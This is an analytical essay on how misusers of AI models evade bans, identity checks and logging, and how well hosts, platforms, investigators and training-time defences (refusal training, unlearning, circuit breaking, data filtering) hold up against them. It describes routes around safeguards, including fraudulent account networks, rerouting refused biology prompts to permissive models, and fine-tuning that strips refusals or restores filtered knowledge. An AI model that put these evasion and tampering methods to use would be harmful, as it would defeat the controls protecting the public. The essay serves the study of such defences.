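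Stolen and resold accounts also hide one user's activity among other people's. The French-speaking hacktivist rotated stolen keys so that the attack traffic blended in with the rightful owners' traffic. According to Anthropic, the Chinese developer Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Spread evenly, that would be about 55 requests per account, which would have left little evidence for an investigator who looked at only one.

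Anthropic responds by using metadata to find accounts that belong to the same relay network. It then tries to trace them to one organization so that it can act against all of them together. In the simple model, this raises q for every replacement account. When Anthropic's systems detect signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, they can also require users to prove their identity, and the company bans those who fail.

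Identity checks make it harder for banned users to return, but criminals already get around them on other services. One group described in Anthropic's report built fake verification pages that relayed everything a victim entered to a real identity check. Once the victim completed the check, the group took over the verified session.

Buying access from criminals is risky too. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude but connected customers to a different model, and its software stole their Anthropic credentials. A novice who has just lost an account may well buy from a seller like this.

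Most of the persistent offenders in these reports are companies, criminal groups or state-backed operators, the attackers best equipped to continue after a ban. The hacktivist's case shows that one skilled person can sometimes continue too. Bans probably work better against the novices in Clymer and colleagues' calculation, who have little money and no staff to open accounts for them, but there is much less evidence about this group.

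A ban can also have an effect when the user returns, if the company has improved its safeguards in the meantime. After the chikungunya platform regained access, its developer used more permissive models for biology prompts that Claude would refuse, and wrote a test that failed if such a prompt reached Claude. The safeguards did not stop the research, and Claude still helped edit its written results and wrote much of the rerouting code. Anthropic had kept Claude from answering the most dangerous requests, but the platform could look for answers elsewhere, as other banned users can by downloading a model.

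### Contracts that leave no logs

Business contracts that rule out data retention can conceal misuse. The chikungunya platform used such a service to hide its customers' queries. Its end users kept reaching Claude through partners with zero-retention access even after the May bans. This supports the sceptic's point that the provider of an API-served model can be unable to see much of its use.

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule and its system of customer-held logs address these blind spots for its most capable models. Such rules can leave out older and weaker models, which may still be good enough for fraud or propaganda.

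### Honest and hostile work that looks the same

Detection also fails when misuse looks like legitimate work. A security researcher and a criminal may both ask how to break into a router. Google Threat Intelligence Group caught one hacking group telling Gemini to act as a security expert and find flaws in router software. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* describes attackers who pose as students in hacking contests known as capture-the-flag competitions. If the model refused every such request, it would also turn away the people who find and repair these flaws.

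In other cases the harmful part is not in the conversation. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, and these personas talked with at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The instructions resembled those for an ordinary role-playing app, and no single exchange showed that the studio was deceiving users or how it made money from them. Anthropic had a similar difficulty with a Russian procurement manager who was evading trade controls, because each request was for something routine, such as a price quote or tender document.

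Biology may be the hardest area for detection and response. In one of Anthropic's cases, a researcher used Claude to build a catalog of animal venoms and a system to optimize their properties. The stated aim was new painkillers and other medicines, but the same system could design substances that paralyze. Anthropic's classifier let most of the work through by design, because it is meant to keep novices away from known biological weapons.

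Anthropic banned the account for getting around its regional restrictions. It does not claim that this scientist, or any of the others in its biology cases, meant harm. These bans therefore show that the company can enforce its rules on where people may use Claude, but they provide little evidence about whether it can recognize hostile research.

A company can consider more than the words of one request. The chikungunya application described civilian researchers, but the work was planned for a military research institute, which helped prompt a wider investigation. Anthropic has concluded that classifiers alone cannot separate good from bad uses in such fields. It argues that the only safe way to serve the most advanced biological abilities is through programs for users whose identity and institution the company has checked. These programs would make enforcement depend less on guessing intent,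 but they require someone to control access and would exclude honest researchers who lack the right credentials.

### Long campaigns and single answers

The simple model ends with one success, but a fraud or espionage campaign needs many. The dating-app studio, for example, generated about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. If the company has a 1 percent chance of noticing each request, independently of the rest, an operation that needs n requests goes unnoticed with probability 0.99ⁿ. That is 99 percent for one request, about 37 percent for 100, and less than 1 percent for 500. Even weak detection will therefore probably catch a long campaign eventually.

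A single short session, by contrast, may be over before anyone can ban the user. In Anthropic's report, a reseller's customer had Claude Opus 5 spend about an hour drafting a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The application focused on weakening a virus, and the classifiers did not block it, but a more dangerous document would take about as long to draft.

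A ban can also matter less late in a longer project. Anthropic banned a group in northern Yemen that had used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. By then the group had test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success. The ban cut off Claude's programming help, but the group kept the code it already had, including a simulation toolkit that runs offline.

Slow misuse projects do leave time to repair safeguards. Clymer and colleagues simulate the sudden public release of a jailbreak that defeats every safeguard. Because novices still need time to carry out their projects, the risk takes three months to exceed the acceptable level, well over the one month that the hypothetical developer allows itself.

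The three-month figure comes from example settings, not data. The paper also acknowledges that its argument is hard to make where a few requests are enough for serious harm, and it leaves open the problem of harms that unfold too quickly for a repair to help. Against those harms, the advantage of an API-served model is mainly that the provider can check who gets access and block an answer before the user sees it.

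## What hosts, platforms and investigators can still detect

A user whom Anthropic bans can switch to an open-weight model, but that model still has to run on somebody's computer, and any harm it contributes to still has to reach a victim. Other companies and public bodies may notice at either point. Premise 3 is that nobody else fills the developer's role with similar effect. Whether it holds depends on how much these companies and public bodies see and how easily a misuser can avoid them.

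| Party | What it can see | What it can stop | How a misuser avoids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host that runs the model for customers | Requests, answers and accounts | Answers and accounts on its own service | Moves to another host or a private copy |
| Distribution platform, such as Hugging Face | Who uploads which model, and how often people download it | Further downloads from its own site | Gets the files elsewhere |
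| Cloud provider that rents out servers | Who pays, and for how much computing | The rental | Buys hardware or rents from someone else |
| DNA-synthesis company | The ordered sequence and the customer | The order | Finds a company that does not screen |
| Malware analyst | Files and network traffic from an attack | Later infections, once defenders know the signs | Removes traces of the model from the malware |
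| Police and abuse hotlines | Victims' reports, seized devices, material in circulation | The offender, usually after some harm | Keeps the material private |

Only the host sees what people ask the model.

### What a host can do

A host is in nearly the same position as a developer that serves its own model. It ties requests to a customer's account and can limit that customer's usage, as *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (2026) explains. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) studies hosted open-weight models using request records from a working service. The paper withholds prompts, account identifiers and network addresses as sensitive, though an abuse investigator would want those records.

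Hosts can also add their own filters. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls that work while a model is running, lists a Google classifier that checks the images users send to Anthropic's models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, for child sexual abuse material. Those models are closed, but a host could put the same kind of filter in front of an open-weight model.

Some developers also host their open-weight models. Adam Hadley, who directs the organization Tech Against Terrorism, notes in CTC Sentinel (2026) that Moonshot began serving its Kimi K3 model on July 16, 2026 and published the weights on July 27. Moonshot can still log activity, ban users and fix problems for everyone who stays on its service.

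The main weakness of hosts as a defense is that there are many of them. A user banned by one host of an open-weight model can open an account with another, whereas a user banned from a closed model has to get past the same company again. In the simple model of repeated attempts, the account at the new host counts as a fresh account with no link to the old one. Routing services such as OpenRouter also spread requests across several providers, so each host may see only part of a user's history, logged under the router's account.

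Some services require no account. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* describes Pollinations.ai, which accepts basic requests without a login, and Duck.ai, which gives anonymous access to several models, including the open-weight Llama 4 Scout. The freeloading study found 513 open-source projects with 1,588 routes into 64 AI services.

Other hosts make the lack of safeguards their selling point. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes Venice.ai, which commissioned a version of a Mistral model that reportedly refuses only 2.2 percent of requests. Venice sells another uncensored model for $0.20 per million input tokens (words or pieces of words). 10a Labs found 77 software projects that used Venice's service or the commissioned model, including at least one clone of WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals. Such a host could still ban someone for a crime,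 but its customers are paying partly to make requests that a stricter company would flag.

### The cost of running the largest models

The strongest objection to premise 3 is hardware. The memory a model needs, in bytes, is roughly its number of weights times the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Compressed to four bits each, they take up 1,400 gigabytes. Holding them requires at least 18 data-center processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the conversation needs additional memory. A model with 8 billion weights, compressed the same way, needs 4 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop.

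Almost nobody can run Kimi K3 at home, so its users depend on hosts or rented servers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the risk from the largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced actors. Employees of Z.AI, a Chinese developer with an interest in this finding because it publishes such models, helped write the paper, but the amount of hardware the models need supports the conclusion. If every host checked its customers and watched for abuse, most people trying to misuse the most capable open-weight models would face some of the same obstacles as on a closed service.

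The objection is weaker for small models. In 10a Labs' collection of models stripped of their refusals, 41 percent of the entries had between 3 and 8 billion weights, a size that consumer hardware can handle. Developers can also use distillation to pass much of a large model's performance to a smaller one, so a task that requires a host today may later run on a personal computer.

A misuser with money can rent servers and load the weights privately. The cloud provider then knows who is paying and how much computing they use, but it doesn't normally read what the customer's software produces. It can end the rental after a complaint or a court order if someone has already traced the harm to that machine. Hadley calls a model's size a logistics barrier that disappears once somebody with the means serves the model to others, perhaps from a country that tolerates it. This already happens on a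 smaller scale. 10a Labs found 110 projects that connect uncensored models to the messaging app Telegram, where people without technical skills can use them.

The people with the most to hide have the strongest reason to leave monitored services, so the share of misusers who rely on hosts can be a poor guide to the share of harm that hosts can prevent. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 90 of 100 misusers rely on hosts, and the hosts stop half of them, or 45 percent of all misusers. If each of the ten with private copies does 20 times as much harm as each of the others, hosted users account for only 90 of 290 units of harm, and stopping half of them prevents about 16 percent of the total.

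In practice, this effect seems strong among people who make sexual abuse images of children. Casper (2025), in the conference talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, said that they favor open models because these run offline on the user's own device, where there is little chance of moderation. State-backed hackers have been less careful. The group behind the September 2025 espionage campaign used Claude on Anthropic's own servers, and a Russian group used a free hosted service for its malware.

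### LAMEHUG and PromptLock

Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, made that malware public in July 2025 in its report *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (2025). The attackers sent government officials emails that appeared to come from a ministry, with the malware, LAMEHUG, in an attached archive. According to The Hacker News (2025), CERT-UA attributed the activity with medium confidence to APT28, a Russian state-sponsored hacking group.

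The LAMEHUG malware got its commands for stealing files from a language model instead of a fixed list. According to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of hacking techniques, it used Hugging Face's API to query Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The model returned one-line Windows commands for collecting system information and documents. LAMEHUG ran these on the victim's computer and sent the results to the attackers.

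Alibaba could not see those requests, but Hugging Face could. Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI*, which covers several such incidents, notes that these calls probably left an audit log and that the AI services could have cut off a campaign that continued. A ban might not have lasted long, since Intezer says Hugging Face's free tier, which requires no credit card, made the method possible. It is unclear whether the malware carried an access token that Hugging Face could have revoked.

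CERT-UA discovered LAMEHUG because people reported suspicious emails on July 10, not because the host noticed it. Splunk's *Analytics Story* notes that traffic to the Hugging Face API is abnormal in most companies, so a victim's own network staff could also have caught it. LAMEHUG shows that a host can have the means to investigate and interrupt misuse of an open-weight model, but not that the host will notice the misuse first.

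PromptLock, which the security company ESET announced in August 2025 as the first known AI-powered ransomware, ran its model without a commercial host. Ransomware locks a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment to release them. ITPro's *Security researchers have just identified what could be the first ‘AI-powered’ ransomware* reported that PromptLock used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b through Ollama, a program for running models on one's own hardware. The model wrote scripts that listed the victim's files, copied selected data and encrypted it.

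Two days later, ESET learned that researchers, not criminals, had built the ransomware. According to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, doctoral candidate Md Raz and colleagues made it to show that a language model could carry out a complete attack. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the researchers had uploaded the sample themselves.

OpenAI had no logs that could reveal PromptLock. ESET's analysts could identify the model and work out what the program did because the file contained the model's instructions in plain language. They could not tell who had written the program or why until the university explained. They had the file only because its makers had uploaded it, which a criminal would try to avoid.

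Malware analysts have since searched for such programs systematically. SentinelOne's *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild* describes two methods, searching files for AI companies' API keys and searching them for embedded prompts. A search of a year of uploads to VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files, found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys. Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* reports that most were harmless programs whose developers had leaked a key. The search for prompts uncovered malware that nobody had known about.

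Malware that calls a local model needs no such key, so only the search for prompts can find it. Attackers can evade that search too. Wiz observes that the attackers in its incidents could have had the AI write the code in advance on their own systems, then tested it and shipped the finished program, which would contain neither a key nor a prompt. Defenders can still catch such a program as they catch other malware, by what it does on a victim's computer, but they may never learn that a model helped write it.

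### What distribution platforms can remove

Hugging Face and similar sites can see who uploads a model, what the uploader says about it and how many people download it, but not what anyone does with it afterwards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removing a model from such sites significantly hinders many casual misusers, but motivated ones can find a copy stored or posted elsewhere.

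10a Labs found 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. Other users had posted 8,164 copies of these under their own accounts, an average of 2.4 per original, compressed and repackaged to run on ordinary computers. Many models also appear in Ollama's separate registry, where users can install one with a single command. After the data collection ended, the profile of Triangle104, an account that had posted 936 repackaged models, disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. 10a Labs says that downstream copies persist.

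In the same data, at least 1,055 accounts produced uncensored models, but just three made 52 percent of the repackaged versions. Removing uploads from a few repackagers would therefore probably affect more of the supply than pursuing the producers one at a time. Removal would mainly make easy-to-install copies scarcer for a while, since the work is largely automated and another account could take it over.

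Public code also shows what some people build with these models. 10a Labs used an AI classifier to sort 1,643 GitHub applications that used or recommended an uncensored model, and classed 411 as explicitly malicious, such as tools for generating malware or committing fraud. The figure is rough because nobody checked the classifier's accuracy against human judgments, and it covers only people willing to publish their code.

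Use restrictions could in principle give platforms and developers another reason to act. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face and found that only 21.2 percent referred to an acceptable use policy. Most of the 500 carried standard open-source licenses, which grant such broad rights that they leave little room to ban particular uses. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, the model family that LAMEHUG used, but Qwen's documentation and license terms don't mention it.

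License information often disappears when someone modifies a model and uploads it again. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026), which maps license data across hundreds of thousands of models, found that half of the models derived directly from Google's Gemma family no longer carried license information. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) followed licenses from models into the applications built on them and found that licenses written specifically for machine learning, some of which prohibit uses such as surveillance, carried over only 4.2 percent of the time. A missing label doesn't necessarily cancel the legal obligation, but a host or platform that relies on the label won't know there is a rule to enforce.

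### Watermarks, fingerprints and a model's ancestry

Several techniques try to link a piece of text or a modified model to its source. One is a watermark, a hidden pattern in what a model produces. In one common design for text, the software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half before each word, then slightly favors one half. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count how many words came from the favored halves. In a 200-word text without a watermark, about 100 would. A count of 130 would be more than four standard deviations above that, which is very unlikely by chance.

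A company can watermark everything its own servers produce, but someone with a private copy of the model can run it with software that leaves the watermark out. Developers can try to train the watermark into the weights instead, but Tse and colleagues note that users can remove it by fine-tuning the model, editing its weights or changing how it generates text.

A fingerprint identifies the model itself, for instance from characteristic answers. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) explores using fingerprints to fill in missing information about a model's origin. Fingerprinting works best when investigators can send prompts to the suspect model, as they could if a criminal offered it as an online service or police seized the computer that ran it. Investigators have far less to compare when all they have is a single scam message.

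Investigators can also reconstruct a model's ancestry from the records that uploaders leave. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), which studied how people publish and reuse models, found that such tracing is rare because documentation is incomplete, not because people lack interest. Each round of modification can hide the one before. Long chains are still uncommon, though. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7 percent of downloads on Hugging Face go to models two or more derivations from the original. Better records could therefore make most downloaded models traceable, as long as uploaders were honest.

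All three techniques can help after harm has occurred. They can show a developer which release criminals are using, help a platform find the descendants of a model it has decided to remove, or suggest that two crimes involved the same modified model. None identifies the user, and learning that a model as popular as gpt-oss-120b wrote a fraudulent email hardly narrows the list of suspects. Investigators also need the email before they can link it to a model, and by then the attempt has already reached someone.

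### Checks further along the path to harm

Some checks work regardless of which model a person used, because they apply to what the person does next. Someone who wants to build a dangerous virus from a model's instructions may need custom-made DNA. Many DNA synthesis companies compare orders with the genetic sequences of known pathogens and check who the customer is, and they can refuse an order. This is one of the few later checks that can stop a project before anyone gets hurt. But not every supplier screens, a buyer can try to disguise an order, and some weapons require no synthetic DNA.

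Other checks begin after the harm has occurred. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) states that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Casper and colleagues reach the same conclusion, citing sources that include the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such images online and has them removed. This evidence comes from material that offenders have already made and circulated, and no developer's logs could have supplied it. A hotline can get an image taken down and police can arrest the person who made it, but neither can withdraw the model. Images that an offender never shares may stay hidden until someone searches the device.

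Terrorism cases also surface late. Hadley's organization has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks, linked to more than 70 deaths, in which people used AI for operational help. The count covers AI tools in general, so it does not show how many plotters used open-weight models. Hadley cautions that arrests and prosecutions reflect conduct from months or years earlier and include only cases that led to a charge. Plotters who ran a model privately and never mentioned it would be especially hard to count, although police might still catch them through informants, purchases or messages to accomplices.

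### Export controls on hosts and cloud services

Governments could require the remaining parties to look more closely. The US Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic treated the use of a hosted model as an export. The government could try the same approach with American hosts of open-weight models and with cloud providers that rent out the necessary processors. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of published weights, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

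Controls on the files themselves are a poorer fit than rules for hosts. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a US rule from January 2025, no longer in force, covered advanced chips and certain closed weights but exempted published weights. Just Security argues that controls on open models would force developers to verify their users' identities, which would end open access while doing little about domestic misuse. A rule for hosts would not restrict downloads, but it would not affect people using private copies either. If it covered only foreign customers, it would also miss domestic criminals.

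Pressure on hosts could also reduce detection. A Lawfare article describes an American debate over making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, in which the Treasury Secretary has called sanctions an option. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations have warned against broad restrictions on open models. If careful American hosts dropped these models, some users would move to foreign hosts or download private copies, which American investigators cannot inspect. Requiring hosts to verify customers and look for abuse would keep more of that traffic where hosts can monitor it. Hadley proposes a version of this in which hosts check customers who run stripped models at scale.

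### How far premise 3 holds

Premise 3 is too strong if it means that nobody except the developer can act. A host can take most of the measures with its own customers that Anthropic can take with Claude's, and for the largest models that may cover most users. But users can choose to run the model without a host, and no host can ban a person from the model everywhere or repair every copy. There is also little public evidence of how often hosts look for misuse. The claim that open release leaves "no detection and response" should therefore be narrowed to say that the developer can't detect or respond to misuse of copies that others run, and that other parties detect misuse inconsistently and can interrupt it even less often.

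The value of this patchy detection depends on the harm. Fraud, hacking and abuse images leave behind victims or files that someone may find early enough to protect the next target. But when a person privately asks a model for help with a weapon, outsiders have nothing to find until that person orders materials, talks to someone or attacks.

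## What training can still prevent after the weights are public

When someone privately asks an open-weight model for help with a weapon, the only safeguards left are the ones its developer trained into the weights. Developers have three main ways to build in these safeguards. Refusal training makes a model tend to decline such requests. Unlearning and tamper-resistant training are meant to block a model's access to knowledge it has already learned. Filtering the training data keeps the model from learning that knowledge at all.

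Unlearning is harder to undo than refusal training, and data filtering is harder still, because the attacker has more to rebuild each time. A model trained to refuse still contains the information, so the attacker only has to change its behavior. After unlearning, the attacker has to restore access to information that largely survives in the weights. After filtering, the attacker has to find the missing material and train the model on it.

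### Refusals

In refusal training, the developer shows the model many dangerous requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for refusing, until it declines similar requests. The model keeps everything it learned earlier about those subjects. Anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away with a modest amount of fine-tuning. The thousands of uncensored models that 10a Labs found on Hugging Face show that many people do this.

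As the simple model of repeated attempts showed, an attacker can sometimes get a harmful answer just by asking many times. This works because the answer is in the weights and the model has to give it only once. If the model had never learned the answer, two hundred attempts would only give it more chances to guess.

*Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by EleutherAI, which co-led a study of data filtering, notes that suppressing a model's knowledge is only plausibly effective where people can reach the model solely through interfaces the developer monitors. Open release therefore weakens refusals as well as removing detection and response. The model is still trained to refuse, but its refusals are easier to wear down because the developer can no longer ban users or repair the weaknesses they find.

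Refusals can still stop a careless or unskilled person who downloads the original version of a model and gives up when it declines. But some developers barely use refusals against certain harms. NIST, the US standards agency, reported that the US and British governments' AI testing bodies evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 and found that its safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw.

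### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

In unlearning, the developer trains a finished model further until it does badly on a chosen subject, while trying to preserve its other abilities. One leading method, circuit breaking, trains the model so that its intermediate calculations are scrambled whenever they resemble those for the forbidden subject, which makes the answer useless. Tamper-resistant training often adds a step in which the developer fine-tunes the model as an attacker would, then adjusts the weights so that the same attack achieves less next time.

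Some researchers have tried training false information into the model instead, such as wrong details about a hazardous procedure. Casper and colleagues point out that these edits don't yet generalize reliably and can disrupt the model's knowledge of related facts.

Researchers who propose defenses often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. Casper and colleagues examined other researchers' attacks on such defenses and put the limit at around several hundred fine-tuning steps. A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model processes a batch of examples. The limit applies even to methods designed to resist tampering, and standard unlearning has repeatedly failed within dozens of steps. Methods that last longer tend to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency.

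These defenses may be so weak because they leave dangerous knowledge in the weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) took models that had gone through circuit breaking and fine-tuned them on Wikipedia articles unrelated to dangerous biology. The protection quickly wore off. Those articles could hardly have taught the models the missing biology, so the knowledge must still have been there. A company that adapts such a model for an innocent purpose might remove the safeguard without noticing.

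### Deep Ignorance and filtered training data

The main experiment in *Deep Ignorance* tested whether a model resists tampering better if it never learns the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, all with the same architecture, 6.9 billion weights and 550 billion tokens of training. They trained one model on the full dataset and the others on versions without the text they had removed about potentially dangerous biology.

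The researchers used WMDP-Bio, a set of expert-written multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. A model that does badly on these questions probably also lacks much of the more dangerous knowledge about real weapons, but nobody tested for that knowledge directly.

The filter first searched each document for terms from a list of suspicious words. More than 90 percent of documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look and were kept. A small classifier, trained on almost 200,000 examples, then selected which of the remaining documents to remove. Running the classifier took about 0.83 percent of the computing work needed to train the model, so the added computation is not a serious objection to this kind of filtering.

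Accuracy is a bigger problem. The stricter of the two filters the researchers tested skipped the classifier and dropped every document the word search had flagged. This removed 8.42 percent of the documents in the main training phase, many of them harmless. Even so, the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge outside biology, common sense and text prediction.

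When the researchers tested the models on the dangerous subject and hid the list of possible answers, so that a model could not choose by elimination, the filtered models did no better than chance. On ordinary multiple-choice questions about the subject, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model, as intended, but circuit breaking lowered scores slightly more than filtering did.

Filtering proved much stronger once the researchers tampered with the models. They fine-tuned them on scientific papers about the missing biology for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted substantially throughout, which O'Brien and colleagues describe as more than an order of magnitude better than the defenses added after training. Fine-tuning on the Wikipedia articles restored none of the missing biology.

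One attack manipulated the filtered models' internal calculations as they answered questions. It worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but failed when the options were hidden. The researchers suspect that it made the models better at taking multiple-choice tests without giving them any new knowledge of biology.

### How much 10,000 steps is worth

Researchers measure durability by how much work an attacker has to do before the unwanted ability returns. They may count training steps, examples, tokens, computing time or human effort, and the choice can make two results look more different than they are. With the batches of 16 that O'Brien and colleagues used, 10,000 examples take only 625 steps. So if a developer reports that a defense withstands 10,000 examples and an outside tester breaks it after several hundred steps, the two results may be consistent.

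A model that resists one way of fine-tuning may fail when an attacker changes the settings or the training text. Casper and colleagues list other modifications that researchers have hardly tried against tamper-resistant models, such as merging the model with another or deleting some of its weights. A figure like 10,000 steps applies only to the attacks that researchers tried, and a determined attacker may find a better one.

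The researchers who built the filtered models also ran the attacks on them, whereas the limit of several hundred steps comes from outsiders attacking other people's work. This difference favors filtering in the comparison. But *Deep Ignorance* also tested circuit breaking under the same attacks and still found a large gap. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), an outside study of smaller models, also found that filtering takes orders of magnitude more computing to undo.

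Three hundred million tokens is a small amount of text, about one token for every 1,800 in the model's original training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 training steps could run several thousand more at very little extra cost. Casper and colleagues estimate that such an attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

Any lasting obstacle for an attacker would probably be getting the training text. The fine-tuning attack used 24,453 documents, and the makers of the WMDP datasets and tests reported spending more than $200,000 on them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help to collect good material. Dangerous material may be harder to assemble than a harmless stand-in, but they leave open how much of it an attacker would need.

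Only the first attacker has to retrain the model. If that person uploads the result, everyone else can get the restored knowledge by downloading it. Evaluators should therefore judge an open-weight model's durability by what the most capable person willing to share a retrained version could do, even if most would-be misusers could never retrain a model.

A newer method makes the first attacker's work harder still. Glarou and Jaggi (2026, *DETER*) combined filtering with active suppression during the original training. Ordinary training adjusts the weights so that the model predicts text better. At intervals, they made the opposite adjustment for medical text, their stand-in for a dangerous subject, so that the model predicted it worse. A one-billion-weight model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical fine-tuning text as one trained with filtering alone before it predicted new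 medical papers as well as an unfiltered model did.

Stronger suppression can also make the model worse at subjects it should keep. Glarou and Jaggi found that this trade-off improved as models grew. Rathi and Radford found that filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in larger models, but their largest model had 1.8 billion weights. Kimi K3 has about 1,500 times as many, and it is unclear whether the trend holds at that size.

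### Where filtering has failed

Casper and colleagues report that a version of filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss, citing *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's study of how dangerous those models could become after malicious fine-tuning. They conclude that filtering may work only when developers get the details right. It is hard to know which details mattered because model documentation often omits how much data the developer removed and how much computing the filtering used.

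A developer may also discover only at the end of a long training run that the filter missed important documents, and correcting this could mean training the model again from the beginning. Nobody knows yet whether larger models, which learn more from each document, need stricter filters. They might also work out dangerous facts by combining harmless ones.

Filtering training data works better against some kinds of harm than others. When researchers removed toxic text, the models did not consistently resist later tampering, and some jailbreaks worked better on them. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because rudeness, or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, doesn't depend on precise facts. A model can learn to be abusive from a few examples, whereas a laboratory procedure contains details that appear in only a small part of the training data.

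But the filtered subject can also be too narrow. Casper and colleagues report that filtering entire fields of science or engineering seems to build more durable safeguards than filtering niche topics. However, filtering out a whole field makes the model less useful to honest users who work in it.

Developers already filter the training data of models that learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of text. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of one such model, Evo 2, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants. Researchers later fine-tuned Evo 2 on some of the missing genomes and improved several of its potentially dangerous abilities. There is no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so researchers can't tell from this experiment how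 much the filtering had reduced those abilities.

### When a document supplies the missing knowledge

A model that never learned a fact can still use it if someone pastes a document containing it into the conversation, or if the model finds one with a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers. They designed the questions to be hard for a nonexpert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when given the abstract.

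Circuit breaking helped here because it interferes with how the model handles the subject, wherever the information comes from. Models with both defenses resisted answering even when the prompt contained the answer. Fine-tuning the models as well removed this protection, and no combination of defenses in the study withstood both attacks together.

Anyone with a private copy of a filtered open-weight model controls its input, so they may be able to misuse it by giving it the right documents, without retraining it.

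How much this weakens filtering depends on how hard those documents are to find and use. Answering a question from an abstract is close to the easiest case. A weapons project might require someone to choose among hundreds of papers, notice that two contradict each other, and work out why an experiment failed. Human experts are better than laypeople at finding answers in their own field. Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of models, but they knew of no direct test in large models.

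Filtering therefore probably protects best against a novice who doesn't know which papers matter. It does less against a trained biologist, who can supply the papers and correct the model's mistakes but also needs the model less.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking is harder to filter out of training data than biological weapons, because attackers and defenders need the same skills and many of those skills come from ordinary programming. A filter strict enough to remove them would also make the model a worse programmer. Casper and colleagues list the overlap between hacking and cyberdefense as an open problem for filtering.

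Moonshot AI provided a rare practical test when it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training. The weights are now available from Hugging Face, where the company's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists 2.8 trillion of them.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarizes Moonshot's report that the model steadily got better at finding and exploiting software flaws as the company scaled up the added training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced the improvement to two sources. One was security-related text in the general data for mid-training, a stage between the model's original training and its final tuning. The other was security tasks in its reinforcement learning, where a model practices tasks and training rewards success.

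Moonshot removed the security material from both stages before the open release and kept the general programming tasks. It then gave the model an in-house test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. For each task, the model received the program, its source code and a short hint. It had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing, with the usual protections switched on.

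Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives Moonshot's results for other models as well:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, published in July 2026 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

Comparing the released model with a build that kept the security material helps separate the effect of removing that material from everything else that changed after K3. The effect was small. Without the removal, the added training would have raised the score by 57.2 percentage points. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth, and the released model still solved far more tasks than K3.

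The remaining gain may have come from general programming skill, or Moonshot's filter may have missed some security material. The published figures aren't enough to tell which. If general skill is the main cause, a stricter filter wouldn't help much unless the developer also accepted a model that is worse at programming.

The three-attempt limit may also overstate the practical importance of the difference, because someone with a private copy can keep trying. If all tasks were equally hard and the attempts were independent, allowing six attempts instead of three would raise the released model's score from 81 to about 96 percent. The increase would probably be smaller, because real tasks differ in difficulty and the model may never solve some of them.

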